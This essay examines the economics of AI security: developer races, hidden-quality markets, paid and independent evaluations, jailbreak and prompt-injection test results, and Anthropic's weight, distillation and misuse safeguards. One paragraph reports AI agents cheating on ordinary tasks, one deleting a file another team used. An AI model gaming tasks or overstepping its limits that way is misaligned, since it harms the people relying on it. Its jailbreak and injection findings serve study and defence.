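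Tsoy's main measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Agencies that exceed the welfare benchmark may therefore do too little once those harms are counted, and counting losses to people who aren't customers would make the shortfall larger. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training. Such errors include some misuse and some attacks on users, but not the theft of model weights.

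Tsoy then adds regulation, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum standard for the agencies has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter one makes their chatbots safer without causing the provider to do less, but if it is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model. A minimum standard for the provider never lowers the total level of safety. When the agencies do some training of their own, a moderate standard for the provider also raises industry profit, because the provider was doing too little. A very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase training but lower profits. Subsidies increase both training and profits at public expense, though the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the firms that benefit from it. Tsoy finds that weak regulation does not reduce safety in this model, although an earlier model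 with only one client firm had implied that it could.

### Races for speed

Some of the worry about competition is about haste rather than security budgets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier developers racing from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but if any developer causes a catastrophe, all three are ruined. In the model, the developers take 18 months if they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

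These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed from an AI Futures Project scenario, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers would choose that pace. Only the 69 months and the accompanying 6% chance of catastrophe are results of the model.

The model is more useful for separating the effects of rivalry from those of external loss. A racing developer ignores two thirds of the danger that its own speed creates, because that part falls on the other two developers. If the prize no longer depended on speed, developers would still ignore the danger to others, but they would slow down and take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33%. The chance is much higher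 when both forces are present because each makes the other worse. Developers also move faster when they have more rivals. Two developers take about 28 months and four take about 15, assuming that adding developers doesn't by itself make a given pace more dangerous.

Gan's model is about the speed of development and does not include security spending. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research. The model is relevant to security only through delay. RAND found that much of the cost of protecting weights is lost productivity, and in Gan's calibration a month's delay lowers a developer's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 7%. That disadvantage could easily outweigh the price of the equipment. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for all three developers, they use some of the added safety to race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls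 only to about 54%. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of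 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The 338 people in the analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect the choice, but the data supported neither prediction.

Choosing Unsafe at 90% can be a reasonable risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, while a player who chooses Safe in every round earns only half.

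The clearest pattern, from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, was that players had roughly double the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again.

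Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer's failures can hurt strangers. A frontier developer also has security staff, a board and a reputation to protect, and the 20-minute game, played for a few pounds, included none of these.

Still, the results are some evidence that people respond to others' carelessness by being careless themselves. If managers do the same, a developer might spend more on security once it knew its rivals were doing so, like the airline that finds it worthwhile to screen bags only if the other airline does. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments as ways to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. However, their players saw their opponent's choice after every round,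 while AI developers rarely see so clearly how well their rivals guard their model weights.

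## Buyers who cannot tell a secure model from an insecure one

Customers usually know even less than rivals do about how well a developer protects its models. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how that kind of ignorance can affect a market. In Anderson and Moore's version of the example, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price ends up near $1,000.

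Anderson argued that software is a lemons market too. Any vendor can say that its product is secure, and buyers have no reason to believe it. They therefore won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to spend money on it.

### How secure models drop out

Suppose a secure AI model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an insecure one is worth 60 and costs 50. Buyers who could tell them apart would choose the secure model, because it creates a gain of 20 for the buyer and supplier to share, compared with 10 for the insecure one. Now suppose buyers can't tell them apart, and 40% of the models on sale are secure. A model picked at random is worth

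0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76

Buyers will pay at most 76, which doesn't cover the cost of a secure model, so suppliers of secure models leave. Buyers then know that only insecure models remain, and will pay at most 60. Everyone who would have bought a secure model gets an insecure one, and half of the possible gain is lost.

If at least half of the models were secure, a random one would be worth 80 or more, and the secure suppliers could stay. But while a used car's quality is already fixed when it goes on sale, a developer can change how much it spends on security. With 60% of models secure, the price could be 84, which leaves a secure supplier a profit of 4 and an insecure one a profit of 34. A secure supplier could gain 30 by quietly cutting its spending, at least until its failures came to light, so a market that starts out mostly secure may not stay that way.

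Software also differs from used cars because, as Anderson and Moore point out, vendors often don't know how secure their own products are. This is surely true of AI developers, who can't list every jailbreak that nobody has tried yet. A developer that can't earn more by making its model secure also has little commercial reason to find out how secure it is.

Buyers' information doesn't have to be very good to keep secure suppliers in business. If a test passes every secure model and fails half of the insecure ones, then out of 100 models, 40 secure and 30 insecure ones pass, and those 70 are worth about 83 on average. Secure suppliers can stay in business at that price if the test costs them less than 3 per sale. If the test caught only a third of the insecure models, secure suppliers would just break even.

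### When buyers can see security and still don't pay for it

Buyers may also choose insecure models because they don't care much about security, or because the benefits go to somebody else. To an outside observer, these cases look just like a lemons market. The table keeps the costs at 80 and 50 and the insecure model's value at 60, and changes only who benefits from the secure model.

| Why insecure models win | Secure model's value to the buyer | Its extra value to other people | What buyers choose once they can see security |
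|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't see security | 100 | 0 | The secure model |
| Buyers don't value it much | 70 | 0 | The insecure model |
| Most of the benefit goes to strangers | 70 | 40 | The insecure model, although the secure one would create a total gain of 30, against 10 |

Publishing reliable security scores would help only buyers who would pay for a secure model but can't tell which models are secure. Buyers who think security isn't worth the extra price would still choose an insecure one. That may be sensible for someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and has little to protect. If buyers are underestimating the danger, a warning might help, but a ranking of models wouldn't. Where strangers bear the losses, as they often do with stolen weights and jailbreaks, even a perfectly informed buyer has no financial reason to pay for their protection. The lemons argument, that buyers won't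 pay more for quality they can't see, therefore fits prompt injection much better, because those attacks often harm the buyer.

### Trust seals on websites

A secure supplier can try to prove its quality with a signal, such as a certificate, but this works only if insecure suppliers find the signal harder to get. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

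Edelman looked up ratings for about 515,000 popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for spyware and gave them single-use email addresses to see which ones led to spam. The technology writer Brian Livingston reports that SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of all the sites as bad, but 5.4% of the 874 sites with a TRUSTe seal. About 47 sites with the seal were therefore bad, while at the overall rate there would have been about 22. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

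A dubious site has the most to gain from a seal, and the issuer has little reason to turn it away. Edelman (2006) notes that issuers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. But fees alone can't be the whole problem. The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal cost between $225 and $5,000 a year, and Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that only 3 of the 284 sites displaying it (1.1%) had bad ratings. About seven would be expected at the general rate of bad ratings, so some of the difference could be luck.

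TRUSTe disputed the findings, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe erred towards trusting them. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that an error in its own database had put a third on its customer list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a harsh rating system would presumably lower the ratings of sites both with and without seals, so it doesn't easily explain why the certified ones did worse.

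### Tests that the vendor pays for

A security test gives buyers more information than a seal, but the company that wants a good result often pays for the test. Anderson and Moore warn that even ordinary companies may shop around for the easiest certifier. A recent AI example shows that a paid test can mislead buyers even if nobody cheats.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well Auto Mode resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and the reported attack success rate was 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

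Both numbers can be right. No successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, even if future attacks come from the same pool as the test. Real attackers don't draw from that pool, because they keep looking until they find something that works. Rehberger's figure has the opposite limitation, because it measures one attack that a specialist designed to succeed, not how often ordinary attacks get through. A customer can't use either number to work out the chance of losing data next month.

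Evaluators who take no fee may still depend on the developers. The non-profit evaluator Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and it received no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025. But according to the policy, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue that year, and donations from OpenAI employees made up another 6%.

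Developers also have power over evaluators because they control access to the models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give testers access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

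The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that no such standard can remove the fear that an evaluator who writes a harsh report won't be invited back. Buyers therefore can't rule out that an evaluator has softened a result, though none of this shows that any has.

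One alternative is to measure security by how much it costs to break. Anderson and Moore describe proposals for open markets in undiscovered software flaws, where a high price would suggest that flaws are hard to find. The economist Rainer Böhme proposed using pairs of contracts instead. One might pay $100 if nobody finds a flaw in a product by the end of the year, and the other might pay $100 if somebody does. If the first contract trades at $70, traders think the product has roughly a 70% chance of getting through the year without anyone finding a flaw. The price reflects the opinion of people who have money at stake and weren't hired by the vendor. But paying people to find flaws may lead them to find more, and some could leak to criminals.

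### What published comparisons show

AI buyers can consult some independent test results. The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to break many models under the same rules, without knowing which model they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a November 2026 contest covering 24 models. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

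That is a 38-fold difference. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 6 attempts for an even chance of breaking Nemotron and about 230 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A determined person might make 230 attempts, and a program certainly could, but that many attempts would give the developer many more chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical or biological weapons. It has results for 54 models, and the table gives those for three releases from November 2026, with the number of attempts calculated on the same assumption of independence.

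| Model | Chemical jailbreaks that worked | Biological jailbreaks that worked | Attempts for an even chance of a chemical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 12 |

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

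In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. In prompt-injection tests, AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

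Buyers can compare models on other qualities too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating isn't a security failure in the sense used here, but a company choosing an agent would probably want to know about a difference that large.

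Buyers therefore know more about security than they would in the simplest lemons market. Jailbreak scores are public and differ widely, but resistance to jailbreaks mostly protects people other than the buyer. Prompt injection scores are more useful to the buyer, although they measure the model and not the whole product. The harm a travel agency's chatbot can do, for example, also depends on which records and tools the agency lets it use.

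### What the public evidence leaves out

A customer cannot learn from a contest how well a developer guards its weights or watches for trouble inside the company. METR had more access than most outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it examined the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Some examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

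METR still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts. This is a single case, and it is about monitoring for a model's own misbehaviour, not protection against theft. But anyone who relied on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

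In theory, buyers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a developer keeps secret. The developer with the best security would then publish its evidence to avoid that assumption. Buyers would grow more suspicious of the developers that hadn't published, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the worst kept quiet. Economists have known this argument for decades, and it is a serious objection to the lemons story.

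Buyers cannot safely infer weak security from a developer's silence when the developer has an innocent reason for it. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would be very useful to somebody planning to steal them. A company may also want to keep information from its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of AI research, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason.

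An inspector who reads the secret evidence and publishes only a verdict could help, whether a law, a large customer or an insurer requires the inspection. The verdict is useful only if buyers trust the inspector, which raises the problems of fees and access again.

### Do sales follow security?

If customers rewarded security, we would expect them to hesitate before adopting models with poor results or unknown security. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open models. Their staff spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and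 competitive with the leading American ones.

The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called the Chinese model Qwen "fast and cheap" (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026).

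But a buyer may understand the security difference and still choose the cheaper model. In the worked example, suppose the insecure model cost 25 instead of 50, and both models sold at cost. The buyer would gain 35 from the insecure model and 20 from the secure one, and so would choose the insecure model even if they saw the difference in security perfectly and valued it at the full 40. Prices may really be that low, since the chairs say leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support.

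How secure a model needs to be also depends on its job. A company that downloads an open model can run it on its own computers, so customers' data need not go to the developer, and it can limit what the model is able to do. This may be secure enough for a chatbot that answers questions about bookings. The committee chairs investigating DoorDash themselves recognised, in their letter to the company, that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

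Hidden quality seems a better explanation for customers further down the supply chain. Anysphere advertised its Composer 2 model as equal to leading American systems at a lower cost, and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Until then, a programmer using Cursor could not have known to look up Kimi's security. The chairs warn that anyone can download a model, rename it and put it into other products without mentioning its origin. They also say that such a model's security may differ from other models' in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

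Some of the possible harm falls on people who didn't buy the model. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A company that uses DeepSeek to answer customers' emails bears none of the banks' losses, and a better security label wouldn't give it a reason to care about them.

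The House investigation is weak evidence about how much security matters to buyers. The chairs picked three companies that already used Chinese models, so the cases leave out companies that looked at the same models and turned them down. They also wanted to bar these models from federal contract work, and many of their objections concern Beijing's influence rather than the models' resistance to attack. Their findings do show that doubts about security haven't kept cheap and capable models off the market. Buyers' ignorance can't be the whole reason, because CAISI had published its DeepSeek results more than a year earlier, although a buyer of Qwen or Kimi would have needed other tests.

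A fairer test would compare customers' choices between models of similar price and ability before and after someone published how well each model resists prompt injection. If sales then moved towards the more secure model, buyers' inability to judge security had been reducing its sales.

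## What AI developers have protected so far, and against whom

If customers rarely pay extra for security, a developer will mostly protect against losses it would bear itself. It would then respond fastest to distillation and slowest to misuse. It would protect model weights fairly well from criminals and industrial spies, who would cost it money, and less well from foreign states, which might use a stolen model mainly against other people. Developers' work on weights and distillation fits this pattern reasonably well, but their work to prevent misuse for biological weapons doesn't.

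Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, so Anthropic may look worse than rivals that publish less.

### How well developers guard their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic and made public a rating that put both companies at or just below SL3, too low to stop skilled state hackers. The newspaper's sources for the rating were two unnamed people, according to Faisal, but two former White House officials spoke on the record. One of them, Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The other, Anne Neuberger, saw a mismatch between the companies' warnings about risk and their spending on security. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity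 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* quotes her as saying they should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't independently confirm the story, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Without internal access, an outsider can miss a weakness as easily as a good but undisclosed defence, so the rating is less certain but not necessarily too low.

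Anthropic had also conceded in an August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, summarises its appendix on weights. Anthropic aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through flaws nobody else knows about, and it says no frontier developer can do so yet. RAND's SL3 does cover some disloyal employees, which may be one reason the reviewers hesitated to give Anthropic the full level.

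The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to the weights, and lets only approved programs run. Staff with privileged access to its cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The limit on outgoing data resembles one that RAND reserves for SL4. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which ones, and its monitoring of AI agents doesn't cover every employee who works on its most sensitive computers. Staying near SL3 also doesn't guarantee protection against small attackers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that a little-known Indian security firm broke into OpenAI, though breaking into a company doesn't necessarily mean reaching its weights.

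Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computers at several providers, some with weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation less rewarding, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A developer that protects its own revenue in these ways may therefore push some attackers towards stealing weights, which would also harm the public.

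### What a higher level would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These measures all slow research. On an isolated network, somebody has to inspect each piece of software before a researcher can use it. Tighter control of suppliers means checking chips and code that a company would otherwise install immediately. If only a few people can use the newest model, everyone else has to wait for them to run experiments.

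Neither company has published what it would cost to move up a level. The best available evidence is about how long the work might take, and it comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company updates. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. It postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on ordinary improvements first.

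By October Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. It spent most of the effort running real work in the prototype to learn how much the security would reduce productivity, and it postponed the matching physical security. It planned to start running some models for users in isolated environments soon. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of ordinary security improvements by July 2027. In the same roadmap, however, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is one of the points at which it recommends SL4 for the whole industry, so the models that most need the stronger defences may arrive before those defences are ready.

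Gan's model of the race between developers gives a rough idea of how much lost time matters. If tighter security slowed research by a tenth, a developer would lose about five weeks a year, and by Gan's figures its odds of beating a given rival would fall by around 8% for each year the slowdown lasted. If the rival slowed by the same amount, neither would lose ground to the other.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers spend money on defending themselves against states. The salaries of former intelligence officers are small compared with the cost of several weeks of delay.

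### Promises that changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy that way. Anthropic narrowed some of the policy's security standards before eventually replacing the promise itself. The dates are in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in the roadmap. The table uses ASL-3, Anthropic's term for its current set of protections, which differs from RAND's SL3.

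| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation | Those models were not yet dangerous enough |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal the weights, and a jailbreak was a likelier route to mass misuse |
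| 24 February 2026 | Separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | If one careful developer paused, careless ones would set the pace |
| 5 May 2026 | Postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months | Ordinary improvements would do more good in the meantime |

The May 2025 change widened an exception that had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons depends on many people getting an unguarded model. That is a fair point about an employee who keeps the weights private or sells them to a single buyer, but a single thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model.

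In the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. It doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case for their safety. If all its competitors have strong precautions, it promises to match them, with delays if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better measure, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily slow down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the roadmap aren't hard commitments either, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

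Like Kunreuther and Heal's airline, Anthropic is more willing to take precautions if others do, although its argument is about the public's safety and the airline cared about its own planes. The argument works well for misuse, where the weakest safeguards set the level of protection. It works less well for theft, unless several developers have similarly capable models. A state that wants the most capable model gains much less from stealing a worse one from a careless company, so the leading developer's security protects the public whatever its rivals do.

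Anthropic adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to keep up would make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the case. Either way, Anthropic comes close to admitting underinvestment in its policy, because it recommends a level of protection for everybody that it won't commit to while others may stay below it. It stops short of a full admission because it thinks that being the only developer to spend the money might leave the world less safe.

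### The response to distillation

Anthropic dropped its commitment on distillation in 2024 but still built defences against it. Distillation threatens a developer's own revenue, so developers have a reason to prevent it even without a public commitment.

According to the August commentary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. Its older defence, the default since Claude Opus 4, is to show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A newer defence covers the remarks a model makes between steps of a task. If a remark is 50 to 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), a smaller model replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. Users can still follow the work, but a rival gains less from training on the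 text.

To test the defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own products and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. By mid-July 2026 Anthropic had applied the paraphrasing to only one model, Claude Fable 5, and it called its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. Customers also see less of what the model is doing, which makes an agent's work harder to check. Mowshowitz accepts that loss as necessary.

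In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned about distillation by six Chinese firms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic published an account on 10 September of the misuse it had shut down since December 2025, in which it accused Chinese companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

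The response to copying has been fairly quick. Anthropic changed what every user of its newest product sees, which didn't require reorganising how its researchers work. But it hasn't managed to stop the copying, despite having strong reasons to. If each of the more than 3 million exchanges that investigators traced to Moonshot counts as a transcript, Moonshot collected about 300 times as many as Anthropic's definition requires.

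### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic has built some of its most elaborate safeguards against biological weapons. It runs filters that block dangerous requests, exempts only trusted users, and pays outsiders bounties for finding ways past the filters. If developers followed incentives alone, we'd expect them to neglect this threat, because nearly all the victims would be strangers.

Anthropic has also built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks. Between April and September 2026, it compared this system with the bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months. Anthropic had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for outdoing the bounty hunters, and met it in October. These results come from Anthropic, which built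 both the filters and the system that attacked them, so they are better evidence of the company's effort than of its models' safety.

Hacking is the other harm Anthropic has spent heavily to prevent. It restricts requests that could help attackers and lets security professionals apply for exemptions. It kept its Mythos models off general sale because they were so good at hacking. According to its page of voluntary commitments, it instead offered Mythos Preview to selected partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The public eventually got Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but blocks more requests. Keeping a finished product from paying customers is expensive, and most of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have been attacked.

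Anthropic is also moving towards keeping records of how customers use its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign may consist of many requests that each look innocent. It could lose some customers who chose it on the understanding that it would keep no records. The records also help customers, since Anthropic has caught intruders using a stolen account to attack the account's owner.

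Everyday crime gets less attention. Anthropic tests its models for help with fraud and forbids it in its usage policy, but the misuse thresholds in its scaling policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. It deals with hacking in a separate framework, which it wrote partly to comply with California law. These priorities have a commercial explanation. Few customers need help with dangerous viruses, so a strict filter loses little business. An epidemic traced to a company's model could put the company out of business, so the developer would itself bear some of the enormous external loss. The losses of Alice and other victims of convincing phishing emails are small, scattered and hard to trace to any model.

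Even the biological filters had a large gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic let contractors who rated its models' answers use the models without the filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had this access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

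The 133 million exchanges were spread among 50,000 people, an average of about 2,700 each. Many contractors had weeks of access, even if most of them spent it on short assigned tasks. This weakens Anthropic's main reassurance, which is that someone building a biological weapon would need help over weeks rather than in a handful of exchanges.

A bug in the distillation defence, by contrast, lasted a few days after Fable 5's launch. This difference is weak evidence that Anthropic watches its own losses more closely than other people's, because engineers check a product most closely in its first week, and nobody was checking a setting that had disabled its own alarm.

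### Is it the incentives?

Part of this record reflects how hard some attacks are to stop. Distillation still gets past developers' defences even though developers lose the most from it, so a gap in a defence doesn't prove neglect. But in Gray Swan's tests, chemical weapons jailbreaks worked about four times as often on Google's Gemini 4 Neon as on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in the same month. Google could presumably have done better with methods that already existed.

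Private developers may not be able to afford defenses against some state attackers. That is a good explanation for the absence of SL5, which assumes attackers with billion-dollar budgets, but a less convincing one for the absence of SL4, which assumes attackers with up to $10 million. A frontier developer can spend many times that amount, although it has to defend every way in and an attacker needs only one. Rosen also wants the government to share classified warnings and specialist expertise, which developers can't buy. Developers therefore can't close the whole gap between SL3 and SL4 themselves, but they can give fewer people access and control suppliers more strictly.

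Developers also do more to protect outsiders than their own losses seem to require. Fear of regulation or scandal may explain some of this, and so may the wish to attract customers and staff with a reputation for caution. But Anthropic gave up months of sales of its best hacking model while rivals competed for the same customers, which a firm that ignored losses to others would probably not have done.

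How much a measure slows a developer's own research seems to predict whether the developer adopts it at least as well as who bears the loss does. Filters, paraphrased reasoning and 30-day records mostly inconvenience customers. Holding a model back from sale costs revenue, but the company's researchers can still use it. The August report, for example, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intends only for internal use. Isolated networks and tight limits on staff access do slow those researchers down, and these are the measures Anthropic has postponed or declined to promise unilaterally. This is what we'd expect if developers cared about the public but cared even more about not falling behind.

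That reading rests mostly on one company's plans, and Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the postponement, which is that simpler improvements would reduce the risk sooner. The productivity tests in its prototype could help settle the question. If isolation took up only a few per cent of researchers' time, postponing it would be much harder to defend.

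## Why Microsoft put security first in 2002, and whether AI has had such a moment

Microsoft was once just as reluctant to let security slow its engineers down. But in early 2002 it took thousands of them off their normal work for about two months to look for flaws in Windows.

### Two worms and a memo

In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, spread through Microsoft's products. Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's program for running websites. On 19 July it infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It defaced some of their websites with the words "Hacked by Chinese!" and made infected machines flood the White House website with traffic. Nimda followed on 18 September and spread by email as well as by attacking IIS. Microsoft had already published patches for the flaws the worms used, but many customers hadn't installed them.

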